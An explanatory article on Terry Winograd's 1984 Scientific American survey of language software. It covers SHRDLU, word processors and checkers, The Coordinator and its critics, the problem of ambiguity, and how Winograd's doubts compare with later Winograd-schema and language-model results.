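# Terry Winograd's 1984 Scientific American Article on Computers and Language

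## Who was Terry Winograd in 1984, and where did the article appear?

*Computer Software for Working with Language* is a 1984 article by Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford University, about what programs can do with natural languages such as English. It appeared in the September issue of Scientific American, a monthly magazine for general readers (volume 251, number 3, starting on page 130). According to the magazine's one-sentence summary, programs handle linguistic symbols "with great facility", and word processing is the example given, but the ambiguity of human language has "vexed" efforts to make computers work with meaning.

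Winograd was 38 in 1984. About fourteen years earlier he had finished SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about a simulated table of toy blocks and became one of the best-known results in artificial intelligence (AI). By 1984 he had come to doubt that such research would lead to computers that understand language.

Winograd's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a mathematics degree from the Colorado College in 1966, a year of linguistics at University College London, and a doctorate in applied mathematics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1970. Combining computing and linguistics was awkward at MIT. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), conducted in February 2000, he recalled open hostility between the camps of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky. He said that Chomsky's students would walk away from him at parties when he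 told them where he worked, and that Minsky wanted to prove his own students could do better linguistics than Chomsky's.

### Syntax, parsing and semantics

Winograd used the linguistic terms syntax, parsing and semantics throughout his writing on computers and language. He explained them to newcomers in lectures at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tokyo in March 1974, which Stanford issued that year as *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. Syntax is the set of rules for combining words into phrases and sentences. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, and only their order shows who did the biting. Parsing is recovering that structure from a string of words. Semantics is the relation between expressions and their meanings. It does not follow directly from syntax, since the subject performs the action in "I ran" but undergoes it in "The dish broke."

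The people who built the first translation programs in the 1950s hoped that a dictionary and some rules for rearranging words would be enough. Winograd used two sentences to show the Tokyo audience why this failed, "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river". Their grammar looks identical, but a translator into Japanese has to treat the cook as the buyer and the river as a location, which requires knowing that rivers do not buy things.

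The dialogue programs of the 1960s avoided the problem by attempting very little. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, searched for patterns such as "I am" and copied the rest of the sentence into a stock reply. It answered "I am therefore I think" with "How long have you been therefore you think". Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems in English by turning phrases into variables, but it could not connect "the number of customers Tom gets" with a later question about how many people buy things from Tom.

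### How SHRDLU worked

Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. He believed, as he wrote in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language* (1971), that a computer cannot deal reasonably with language unless it can "understand" the subject under discussion. His 1973 book chapter, *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, described the resulting dilemma. A person's knowledge of language can't be separated from the rest of what that person knows, and nobody could hope to give a program all of it. His solution was "picking a tiny bit of the world to talk about". Minsky had suggested children's stories, but Winograd wanted something more concrete, and colleagues in the laboratory were already building robot arms that moved blocks around a table.

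The program had three main parts. A parser used a fairly comprehensive grammar of English to find units such as clauses and noun groups ("a big red block") in each typed sentence. Semantic routines interpreted the words and structures the parser found. A deductive system looked up facts, drew conclusions and planned the movements of a simulated arm, which the user watched on a television screen. Replies took 10 to 15 seconds on average.

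The program stored facts about the scene as short database entries, such as "B1 is a block," "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2." It turned an English phrase into a search through those entries. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid," it looked for a block, checked that the block was red and had equal sides, looked for a pyramid, and checked that the block supported it. If a check failed, the program went back to its last choice and tried another object.

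Most complete language programs of the time ran such stages one after another, so that the parser finished before any interpretation began. SHRDLU's parts worked concurrently. One command in the published dialogue shows the benefit:

- The user typed "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The sentence has two readings. Either a pyramid that now stands on the block should go into the box, or the pyramid should go onto the block that is in the box.
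- The parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single noun group.
- A semantic routine examined that fragment at once. Because "the" signals a particular object, the routine searched the database for a blue pyramid standing on a block. There was none.
- The failure sent the parser back. It now took "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "on the block in the box" as the destination.
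- The program carried out the command and printed "OK".

A person would settle the matter by glancing at the table, and SHRDLU could settle it by searching its database, which listed every object in its world and where each one was. At another point the user said there had been five blocks to the left of the box, and the program answered that there had been only four and listed them. It could safely correct the user only because its record was complete.

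SHRDLU could answer questions about its own actions for a similar reason. To grasp one block while holding another, it set up a goal (grasp the first block), a subgoal (get rid of the second), a further subgoal (put it on the table), and so on down to a movement of the hand. It kept selected parts of this tree of goals, and answered a "why" question by moving one step up the tree and a "how" question by moving down. When the user asked why it had picked up a certain pyramid, the program answered that it had done so to get rid of it. When the user kept asking why, it answered that this was to clear a red cube, then that it was to build a stack, and then gave the last possible answer, "because you asked me to".

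Yorick Wilks, another language researcher at Stanford, assessed SHRDLU in his 1974 survey of the field, *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*. He noted that the program had a vocabulary of about 175 words and a logically closed world, in which "block" meant a solid object. Wilks doubted that its rules could choose between senses if the word could also mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition. Its entry for "pick up" was a procedure for grasping an object and raising the hand, which would not help it interpret a sentence about a traveller who "picked up my bags" and ran to catch a train. He suggested that, as far as meaning went, the program was arguably about organizing goals in a block-moving problem and hardly about natural language at all. Wilks still thought it was a good piece of research. Few earlier AI programs could assign any structure to a reasonably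 complex English sentence, and SHRDLU combined knowledge of language with knowledge of a world in one working system.

Winograd had made part of this criticism himself. His 1973 chapter ends with the program's shortcomings, the more serious being that SHRDLU hardly modelled the person it was talking to. In "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke", "it" refers to the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and to the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. A listener works this out from what people do with tools and polish and from what the speaker probably intends. Winograd conceded that SHRDLU's rules covered "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

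### How his view changed

Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 as a visiting assistant professor and became an associate professor in 1979. From 1972 to 1983 he was also a consultant to the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a corporate laboratory near the university. Over these years he gave up SHRDLU's design first, and only later the hope that had led him to build it.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave most of AI a poor prognosis in a report to Britain's Science Research Council, but he saw SHRDLU as one of the few hopeful signs. Wilks noted with some surprise that, only a year later, Winograd had stopped work on the program and begun another on entirely different principles. In a survey lecture at an AI conference at Stanford in 1973, Winograd had already placed SHRDLU in the "first generation" of language systems and described a second generation built by other people.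 Wilks called the lecture one of "extraordinary modesty in a field not known for its small claims".

Winograd counted differently in the Tokyo lectures, where he put ELIZA and STUDENT in the early group and SHRDLU in the "second generation" with William Woods's LUNAR, which answered geologists' questions about moon rocks. The Tokyo text is Winograd's own and Wilks's is a report, but they need not conflict, since the labels depend on where one starts counting. On either count, Winograd regarded SHRDLU as work that the field was leaving behind.

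In 1974 Winograd told the Tokyo audience that current systems were brittle. One wrong word or missing fact made them fail completely, where a person would guess what the speaker must have meant. He thought the remedy was to fit each sentence into larger structures of knowledge. In one of his examples, a children's story, Janie shakes her piggy bank, takes "the nickel" and goes to the store. The reader has to infer that the nickel came out of the bank, and a program needs an expectation about piggy banks to do the same. He predicted that large systems using such ideas would appear within a few years and perform significantly better.

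By January 1983, twenty months before the Scientific American article, his tone was very different. In an interview with the French newspaper Le Monde, *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983), he said that a computer has, in one sense, "no more ideas than a book", and that it would never handle every unforeseen situation because it lacks the brain's spontaneous ability to adapt. He also described language as a form of action. Someone who says "I will come tomorrow" makes a promise and so changes the situation, but a computer cannot give its word because it is not a member of society.

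He credited this view to Fernando Flores, with whom he was writing a book that came out in 1986. Flores had been an economics minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and had spent three years in prison after the coup. He came to Stanford on a research post that two professors had arranged so that he could be released. Winograd told the newspaper that, trained in mathematics and computing, he had thought of language more as a formal system until Flores changed his mind.

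John McCarthy, who had built up Stanford's AI laboratory, added sharp comments to an English translation of the interview. "Well it seems Terry doesn't believe in AI at all," he wrote. His main objection was that anything may look spontaneous to someone who does not understand its mechanism. He argued that a programmer need only foresee situations in sufficient generality, not each one, and that a computer might well be capable of doing what it promised. One of McCarthy's colleagues suggested in the same file that some of the interview's vagueness may come from the interviewer and the translation. Even so, Winograd's "never" is much stronger than the judgment in Scientific American's summary, which was only that attempts had run into difficulty.

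Winograd's later recollections need more caution. In December 1991 Arthur Norberg interviewed him for the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive of computing history at the University of Minnesota. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he discussed his education, Minsky's group at MIT, his move to Stanford, his research on language at Xerox PARC and his funding from the Defense Department's research agency. He also compared the MIT and Stanford approaches to AI.

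In the 2000 interview, Winograd told Vendelø that he had never had a philosophical commitment to AI and had used computers as a tool for finding out how language works. He added that he had probably always been working on how people and computers interact without realizing it. The early record is less clear-cut, since Vendelø's introduction lists understanding what intelligence is and how to put it into computers among SHRDLU's aims. In another 2000 retrospective, Winograd named conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, as an influence on his "complete shift of research direction". Recalling the early 1980s, he said he was out of AI for about five years, writing philosophy without being a philosopher, and had no label for his work. The 1984 article seems to belong to that period.

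### The software issue of September 1984

Scientific American devoted all the feature articles in that issue to software. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, wrote the opening overview. The contents of *Volume 251, Issue 3* (1984) then list three articles on how software is made and run. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, wrote about data structures and algorithms, Lawrence Tesler about programming languages, and Peter Denning and Robert Brown about operating systems.

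Six surveys of the uses of software follow, beginning with Winograd's on language. Andries van Dam wrote on graphics, Michael Lesk on information management, Alfred Spector on the control of physical devices, Stephen Wolfram on science and mathematics, and Douglas Lenat on "intelligent systems". The authors were specialists, but most of the readers were not. The issue also carried the magazine's regular departments, including The Amateur Scientist and Computer Recreations.

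Most of the magazine's summaries explain a technique or describe a growing use. Van Dam's, for example, says that interactive graphics is "fast becoming the standard medium of communication" between computers and their users. Winograd's is the only one that reports a line of work in trouble. Because AI had its own article, Lenat's, at the end of the features, Winograd's survey treated language software as one kind of software, alongside the articles on graphics and databases. It covered word processors as well as the attempts to make computers understand language for which he was known.

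## What did the article say language software could do well?

Winograd thought software could handle linguistic symbols well, and the only example in Scientific American's summary is word processing. A word processor stores a text as a sequence of numbers, one for each character. In ASCII, the standard code on most small computers of the time, "cat" is 99, 97, 116. To insert a word, the program shifts the later numbers along and writes new ones into the gap. To find a word, it compares numbers. To break a line, it adds up the widths of the characters until the next word no longer fits. None of these steps depends on what the words mean, so the program handles a contract and a page of gibberish in the same way.

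Some typical mistakes have the same cause. If a user replaces every "man" with "person", "manage" becomes "personage". The program has carried out the command correctly, since "manage" contains the letters "man". The damage is usually small, because the writer can see the mistake on the page and fix it.

Winograd later described the distinction in general terms in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (1987). He extended syntax, which takes no account of meaning, from sentences to things such as invoices and spreadsheets. He called the word processor a generic tool. Its designers make it handle words, sentences and paragraphs, but don't need to know what people will write about.

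### Spelling, grammar and style checkers

A spelling checker adds a list of words to this machinery. Suppose someone types "Tell teh guests to leave their coats over their." The checker splits the text at spaces and punctuation and looks up each string in its list. It doesn't find "teh", so it marks the word and may suggest "the" after trying swaps of neighbouring letters. It misses the error in the last word, which should be "there", because "their" is in the list. It may also mark a correctly spelled surname that isn't in the list. The checker only identifies strings missing from its list, and the writer decides which of them are errors.

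A program that can parse English has reason to flag a wrong "their" at the end of a sentence, because the word normally introduces a noun. Parsing does not help with "The judge ordered a new trail," because every word is in the dictionary and the grammar is fine. A reader suspects that the writer meant "trial" only from knowing what judges usually do.

In the mid-1980s, programs that checked grammar and style as well as spelling were already in use. Kempen (1986), in *Beyond Word Processing*, called them "linguistic editors" and gave the Writer's Workbench, from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, as a good example. *Text Processing and the Writer's Workbench* traces part of it to a machine that read text aloud and put the emphasis in the wrong places. Lorinda Cherry worked on a program to label each word's part of speech, because stress can depend on it. For example, English speakers stress the first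 syllable of "record" when it is a noun and the second when it is a verb. A program can also use these labels to assess style by counting passive verbs or measuring how heavily a writer relies on nouns. A high count may indicate that a paragraph is dull, but not whether it is true.

IBM's experimental EPISTLE system, intended for business letters, analyzed syntax in more depth. It parsed whole sentences, so it could catch a plural verb with a singular subject.

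Kempen was fairly hopeful. He expected office computers to act as linguistic consultants that helped people write and translate documents. He thought the full version was unlikely before the 1990s, but that existing microcomputers could handle substantial parts of it. The products of the time still mostly didn't deal with meaning. A reviewer for COMPUTE! (1988), a home-computing magazine, tried a program that ran behind a word processor and explained a writer's errors on request. It correctly objected to "alot". It had rules for "all but the semantic level of language", which its designer was still working on.

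### How The Coordinator handled requests and promises

Winograd also worked on software that helps people deal with each other through language. In their 1986 book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, he and Flores complained that designers had reduced communication to the transfer of information. The 2017 blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* quotes a passage in which they called computers "equipment for language" and expected them to create new possibilities for speaking and listening. Their main example was The Coordinator, a message program for IBM personal computers that Flores's company, Action Technologies, sold to businesses.

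The design applied the view of language as action that Winograd had described to Le Monde in 1983. The philosopher John Austin had developed it into a theory of speech acts, the things people do by saying something, and John Searle later sorted these acts into five kinds according to their point:

- assertives commit the speaker to something being the case
- directives try to get the hearer to do something
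- commissives commit the speaker to a future action
- declarations change a situation by announcing the change, as in a wedding
- expressives convey a state of mind, as an apology does

The Coordinator dealt mainly with directives and commissives, which Winograd informally called requests and promises. He pointed out that the wording often does not show which act a speaker is performing. "It's time for lunch" can be a remark or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom. Answering "a dollar" to the question "Can you give me anything?" is a commitment, though the answer contains no word for promising. To recognise such acts from the text, a program would need the background knowledge the two people share.

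Users of The Coordinator began a message by choosing "Request" or "Offer" from a menu, so the program did not have to infer their intent from a typed sentence, as SHRDLU did. For a request, it displayed "What is your request?" and accepted any text. It then asked for up to three dates: when the recipient should respond, when the work should be complete, and when to send an alert. The program did not analyse the message, so two colleagues who often ate together could send just "Noon?" as a request.

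The program's own knowledge was a small diagram of the stages a conversation can pass through and the moves that lead from one to the next. Suppose a manager sends a colleague one of Winograd's sample messages, "Can you send me that report we were talking about?" The main moves are these:

| Stage | Colleague's moves | Manager's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Manager has made the request | Promise, make a counter-offer or decline | Withdraw the request |
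| Colleague has promised | Report completion, or cancel with or without a new promise | Wait, or withdraw the request |
| Colleague has reported completion | Wait for the manager's answer | Accept, which closes the conversation, or reject, which returns it to the previous stage |

The colleague opens the message, selects "Answer" and picks "Promise" from the menu. The program writes "I promise to do as you request", which he can send as it is or add to. The next time he selects "Answer", the option to decline is gone, because he has already promised. Later he sends the document and chooses "Report-completion". If it is the one the manager wanted, she declares herself satisfied and the conversation closes. If he has sent last year's version, she rejects his report of completion, and the program again lists his promise as outstanding.

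The program cannot distinguish these two outcomes. It has no information about which document they were discussing, and the work itself happens outside the conversation it records. Winograd called the terms of a request its "conditions of satisfaction" and insisted that they do not exist independently of the people interpreting them. Two people can sincerely disagree about whether one of them has kept a promise. When they do, the Coordinator shows that the conversation is still open, and they have to settle the disagreement themselves.

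The Coordinator gave users a record of commitments in return for labelling their messages. Ordinary electronic mail linked messages by little more than "Re:" in the heading, but the Coordinator could list every conversation in which someone was waiting for the user and, separately, every one in which the user had promised something. These lists differ because a person who has received an offer owes a reply but has not yet promised anything. Users could also ask for all commitments due on a given date. They could use a "Free-form" option for remarks that fitted none of the formal moves.

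Winograd used an example from a Norwegian hospital to show how much such records can leave out. The researcher Jens Kaasbøll had studied nurses on a ward for children with breathing problems, where some medicines were missing from the patients' cards. When he asked about these "mistakes", one boy's nurse explained that everyone knew the boy would get his medicines anyway. Someone had erased the entry only because the boy had spent some days in intensive care. A database with the same blanks would have had the same problem, because the staff used their own knowledge to interpret a blank.

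Kaasbøll also timed one day's review of the medicine records. It lasted almost four hours, of which at most 30 minutes was effective paperwork. The nurses spent only a small part of those 30 minutes updating and comparing forms, and the rest on short conversations the records prompted, such as finding out why a medicine had not arrived or reminding a colleague of a forgotten test. Winograd warned that automating the review could remove the occasion for these conversations. Nobody had installed a computer system on the ward, so the example shows how he thought about design but does not test his software.

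### Did the categories discipline the people who used them?

The Coordinator became well known among researchers studying computers in group work. In a survey of the field, Ellis (1991) named it as a commercial example of "groupware", software for people working together. The most prominent criticism came from Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox PARC. She was concerned that the program made people interpret in someone else's categories, though she did not dispute that people should do the interpreting.

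Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that software built on speech-act theory carries "an agenda of discipline and control" over the members of an organisation. She drew on detailed studies of recorded conversation, which had found that speakers often form their intentions during an exchange, partly in response to the listener's reactions. A menu requires the sender to settle on an intention beforehand, and the program then keeps a record that colleagues or superiors can use to hold the sender to account. She compared this to making artists paint from a simple scheme of primary colours, even though artistry depends on responding to circumstances as they develop.

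Suchman also noticed a tension in the designers' claims. Flores and Graves (1988), writing with Winograd and Bradley Hartfield, described technology as the design of practices, such as word processing, and presented The Coordinator as a remedy for confused ways of working. But they also reported that it worked best where authority was stable and people knew what others expected of them. Suchman concluded that the program reproduced an existing order more than it helped people create one.

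Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with the example of bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business out of his pocket, paying for purchases from it and putting the takings back in. As the business grew, both he and the tax authorities needed records of what money had come in and gone out. If every firm or clerk had their own system of accounts, nobody could match one set of books against another. Winograd thought that large, dispersed organisations need a common way of recording commitments for the same reason. He said the categories were not meant to capture everything in human conversation, and compared them to a notation for dance, which does not prevent people from studying dance in other ways.

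He also conceded that explicit categories suit some settings better than others, that the people whose work they describe have to take part in designing them, and that it is dangerous to believe they capture everything that matters. After these concessions, the bookkeeping analogy supports having some common system, but it does not settle who should design it. Suchman made this her main point in *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995). She accepted that general categories can be useful and that a managerial viewpoint is not oppressive in itself, but she objected to presenting managers' concerns as universal, because this hides everyone else's.

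There is little evidence of how well The Coordinator worked in practice. Winograd wrote in 1987 that it had improved work in a variety of settings, but gave no measurements. Suchman pointed to a 1986 field experiment and a 1990 study by Christine Bullen and John Bennett, in which users adopted some features and ignored others. She suggested that if the program succeeded, its adaptability might explain this better than the theory behind it. She acknowledged in 1995 that she had based her critique on the designers' publications, and she had not studied people using the program.

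Winograd's curriculum vitae lists Action Technologies, the product's seller, as a long-term consulting client from 1987 to 1996, so he had a tie to the company when he defended the product. This makes his less flattering observations more credible. He reported in 1994 that the approach had done much better at managing engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than at organising communication among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He thought people were more likely to welcome explicit structure where they already worked with forms and fixed procedures, and to resent it where they had been using ordinary email.

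Jonathan Grudin, then at the research consortium MCC in Texas, argued that software for groups so often disappointed its makers because the people who had to do the extra work were often not the ones who benefited. In The Coordinator, the sender chooses the labels and enters the dates, while a manager following the work may gain most from the resulting lists. Winograd maintained that labelling did not feel like extra work to users, because menu choices replaced some of their typing. Grudin also considered such systems extremely difficult to evaluate, which made it hard for developers to learn from experience.

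## Why did Winograd think programs could not deal with meaning, and was he right?

The Coordinator's menus spared the program from having to work out what a sentence meant. Programs that attempted to do so had run into ambiguity, the obstacle named in Scientific American's summary. A sentence can have more than one possible reading for several reasons:

- Word sense: "He declined" can mean that a man refused or that his health got worse, as Lehmann (1978), in *Machine Translation*, pointed out.
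- Sentence structure: in "slow neutrons and protons", either both kinds of particle are slow or only the neutrons are.
- Reference: in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the grammar allows "they" to be either group.
- Speaker's intent: "Do you know what time it is?" can be a request for the time or a rebuke to someone who has come home late.

People seldom notice these ambiguities. Someone who hears "He declined" in a conversation about a job offer is unlikely to think of illness. Most early programs had no conversation to draw on. Winograd (1973) had complained that they dealt almost exclusively with single sentences, which people hardly ever use in isolation.

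### How structural readings multiply

In "I saw the man in the park", the phrase "in the park" can describe the man or where I saw him, so the sentence has two possible structures. Adding "with a telescope" raises the number to five. If "in the park" modifies "man", then "with a telescope" can modify "park", "man" or "saw". If "in the park" modifies "saw", then "with a telescope" can modify only "park" or "saw", because English phrases of this kind do not normally cross. A third phrase brings the total to 14 and a fourth to 42.

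Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982), recognised these totals as Catalan numbers, a well-known mathematical series. Their main example was "Put the block in the box on the table", which has two possible structures. Adding a third phrase raises the number to five, and a fourth raises it to 14. The series starts one phrase later here because one phrase must give the destination that "put" requires.

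The same numbers count the ways to arrange matched pairs of brackets, and each arrangement corresponds to one way of grouping the phrases. Three opening and three closing brackets have 20 possible orders. In 15 of these, a closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it needs, which leaves five valid arrangements.

Church and Patil tested the prediction on EQSP, a parser they had helped write, with sentences such as "It was the number of products of products of products". The parser found exactly the predicted number of structures each time, up to 4,862 for nine phrases. Ambiguous words increase the number of structures. In one of their examples, "total" could be a noun, which allowed five structures, or a verb, which allowed two, so the parser had to consider seven.

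They proposed that a program should store the possible structures in a table and look them up by the number of phrases. The work would then grow in proportion to the length of the sentence, rather than with the cube of the length, as it did in their existing parser. Listing the readings this way takes little computation, but the program still has to choose one. SHRDLU could choose by searching its complete record of the blocks on its table, but a program reading a newspaper has no such record of the world.

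### Why grammar cannot settle a pronoun

Winograd's 1972 sentence about the councilmen became the best-known illustration of this problem. In "they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. A rule that always picks the subject of the sentence is right only for the first version, and a rule that always picks the nearest plural noun is right only for the second.

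Readers rely on knowing that councils are responsible for public order and may refuse a permit to people who call for violence. A programmer could write that down as a rule, but the rule would not help with "because they had missed the deadline", which requires knowing how people apply for permits.

A translator often has to work out who "they" refers to. If the demonstrators are all women, the French for "they" is "ils" for the councilmen and "elles" for the demonstrators, so a program must decide who feared violence before it can choose the pronoun.

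### Translation and question answering in 1984

In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in machine translation, argued from such cases that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible (Hirst 2013). He reasoned that choosing the right reading often takes encyclopedic knowledge that a computer could never have. In his most famous example, a child finds a lost toy box, and "the box was in the pen". The pen must be a playpen, since toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens.

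The slow neutrons example also came from Bar-Hillel. In a passage quoted by Wilks (1977), he wrote that expert translators use background knowledge to resolve ambiguities, "mostly subconsciously". He said a machine would have to leave them unresolved or apply a mechanical rule that would often be wrong.

Yet by 1984 governments and companies were using a growing number of translation systems, according to Slocum's survey of the field, *Machine Translation* (1984). The US government had stopped funding the research by late 1975, after a damning report from the National Academy of Sciences in 1966. Some of its agencies kept using the programs because they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly.

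These systems were useful partly because people corrected their output. Slocum pointed out that a more senior translator revised essentially every human translation meant for publication abroad, and that Siemens revised even its translated internal messages. A program therefore only had to produce a draft worth correcting. The alternative was a technical translator, who was hard to find and managed four to six pages a day. Other systems paused so that a person could choose the right sense of a word or decide where a phrase belonged.

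"Direct" translation systems, each built for one pair of languages, also avoided part of the problem by resolving an ambiguity only if the target language required it. The German "langsame Neutronen und Protonen" is ambiguous in the same way as the English "slow neutrons and protons", so a program can translate the phrase correctly without determining which particles are slow.

Slocum worked for Siemens at a University of Texas research centre that had its own translation system, METAL, so he had a stake in the field's reputation. But his account is compatible with Winograd's judgment in Scientific American. Slocum called machine translation useful though imperfect, and in the systems he described, people still supplied much of the understanding. He also noted that Bar-Hillel eventually withdrew his strong opposition and accepted that users had to define "high quality" for each situation.

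Question-answering programs worked because they were limited to narrow subjects. Winograd had described several in his Tokyo lectures. Bertram Raphael's SIR could learn from typed sentences that a nostril is part of a nose, a nose is part of a person, a professor is a teacher and a teacher is a person. It then answered yes to the question "Is a nostril part of a professor?" But it recognised only ten or twelve sentence patterns.

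LUNAR, the moon-rock program, accepted much more complicated English. It could turn a question about the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks into a database search and return a number. But the database held only a few kinds of information about each sample, and because the program dealt only with minerals, it did not need a way to tell rock samples from rock music.

### The argument from background

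Winograd had come to believe that programmers could never finish adding the facts a program would need to deal with meaning. In his 1983 interview with Le Monde, he said that formal structure is only a small part of language and that programmers would have to include the cultural context. McCarthy replied in his comments that ordinary facts of the kind SHRDLU used might be enough, and that it was "a bit fancy" to call them a cultural context. If McCarthy was right, supplying the background would take a long time but would be ordinary work.

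Winograd had described this change of mind in *What does it mean to understand language* (1980), which is partly a personal history of his work. Ringle noted in *What Can Philosophy Contribute to the Study of Natural Language Processing?* that Winograd's paper credited philosophers with a positive influence. Winograd and Flores give the fuller argument in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986).

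In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, looks inside and can't find any. The other person explains that the water is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer was true but useless to someone who wanted a drink.

A programmer might try to fix this by defining "water in the refrigerator" as a drinkable amount in a container. The definition fails when a repairman looking for a leak asks the same question. Adding a clause about leaks would still not cover someone who wants to keep photographic film dry. Each definition also uses words, such as "drinkable", that need interpreting themselves. Winograd and Flores concluded that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit".

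They took much of this from two German philosophers. Martin Heidegger held that people are already involved in the world before they step back to examine things as separate objects, rather than first observing it from outside and then interpreting it. Hans-Georg Gadamer wrote that our "prejudices", meaning whatever we bring to a situation beforehand, make it possible for us to experience anything. On this view, background can't be removed from understanding and stored in a list.

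The refrigerator example is good evidence that no list of meanings will cover every situation, but weaker evidence that a program needs a complete list, since people answer the question without one. McCarthy's point that a programmer can foresee situations in general terms applies here too. Winograd's argument also concerns what people can write down, and a machine might acquire background knowledge in some other way.

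Winograd and Flores had a further reason for denying that computers understand. *Creativity And Commitment* quotes their definition of understanding as "a commitment to carry out a dialog" that is open to everything the two people bring to it. By this definition, a computer that can't commit itself to anything does not understand, however good its answers are. This standard is much stricter than the one Winograd used in Tokyo in 1974, when he said that we can usually tell a person has understood if he answers a question appropriately or does what someone has requested.

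They also applied their theory to their critics. *On understanding computers and cognition*, their 1987 reply to the book's reviewers, attributed the reviewers' very different readings to their different backgrounds.

### Sloman's defence of machine understanding

The philosopher Aaron Sloman defended the opposite view in a 1985 paper, *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* His main target was John Searle, who had argued that a program only shuffles symbols that mean nothing to it. Sloman replied that even an ordinary computer without any AI software uses some symbols that mean something to the machine itself. An address picks out a place in its memory, and an instruction makes it do something there, such as replace one number with another.

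He treated understanding as a collection of abilities, some of which a machine can have without the rest. He thought that once we know which ones it has, arguing about whether it "really" understands is mostly arguing about a definition.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that symbols in a computer can't refer to anything. It is a weaker answer to Winograd and Flores, because a machine can find a place in memory without knowing why someone is asking about water. But Sloman's approach turns their objection into a question about a specific ability, which a later machine might have.

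Winograd's own position was narrower in his 1991 essay *Thinking machines*. He compared AI's techniques to bureaucracy and argued that AI as people then conceived it could produce only a bureaucratic kind of intelligence. He blamed the philosophy behind the research, which he called "patchwork rationalism", rather than the circuits or logic of computers. This leaves open whether a computer built on other principles could do better.

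*Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of the computing journal *Informatica*, reprinted the essay and asked whether Winograd and Hubert Dreyfus had been right. Its editors believed they had. The issue also reprinted an essay by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart about a rival tradition in AI, which tried to model the brain's connections and let the machine learn. Frank Rosenblatt, a founder of that tradition, had suggested in 1962 that researchers might discover what kind of system could develop an ability before they worked out the logical structure behind it. If so, a machine might be able to learn our background knowledge even though we cannot write it all down.

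### Winograd schemas and language models

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on the councilmen sentence. It uses pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas. At a competition in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, not far above guessing.

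By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar questions scored about 90% on Levesque's original set. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but the improvement is far too large for that difference to explain. Nobody had given the model a rule about councils and permits. Its training adjusted millions of numbers to make it better at predicting missing words in text, and then at answering such questions.

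A high score does not prove that a program used the knowledge a person would use. If "demonstrators" appears near "advocated" more often than "councilmen" does, a program could pick the right answer from that association alone. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to remove such clues in *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. The best model at the time scored 79% on them, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023.

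Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the challenge, reviewed its history with other researchers in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that this showed human-like common sense.

Language models have also changed translation. At the 2024 WMT conference, the main annual comparison of translation systems, a general-purpose language model was among the best systems for most of the language pairs. Current models also answer questions on almost any subject, whereas LUNAR answered only questions about moon rocks.

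Winograd was largely right about the programs of 1984. They could not reliably choose between possible meanings outside a narrow subject, and the useful translation systems depended on people to correct or guide them.

His doubts about hand-written rules have also held up well. Researchers tried for decades to supply background knowledge by hand, but the large improvement on sentences like his came from training programs on text. This is what we would expect if much of that knowledge is too hard to write down, though it doesn't prove that rules could never have worked.

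Winograd was less successful when he generalised to all computers. In the 1983 interview he said that what a computer can learn is, in a sense, predetermined by its initial structure. He thought it improbable that a computer could ever ask questions its programmer had not foreseen. One of McCarthy's colleagues had accepted that computers were much less adaptable than people, but added that "'never' is a very long time". McCarthy commented that asking unforeseen questions seemed "not very difficult", and language models now do it routinely.

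Present language models give appropriate answers and carry out requests, so by the test Winograd used in 1974 they understand a great deal. But he warned in the same lectures that people read their own understanding into a program's replies, and that a good reply may come from a special-purpose trick. ELIZA's trick failed as soon as someone typed an unusual sentence. Language models cope with unusual sentences on many subjects, so a trick of that sort can't explain their performance, though it may explain a particular answer.

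Under the 1986 definition, however, understanding requires commitment, so better answers alone will not settle whether a machine understands. That depends on whether the machine can be responsible for what it says, and so partly on how people choose to treat machines.

Winograd has lately been more concerned with how people use AI. He told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that he had stopped assuming he was modelling human thought and had begun to ask what helps or hurts people when they use computers. He thinks what machines take over depends on what people let them take over. An earlier profile in strategy+business, *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?*, described him as neither thrilled nor overly concerned about AI's potential.

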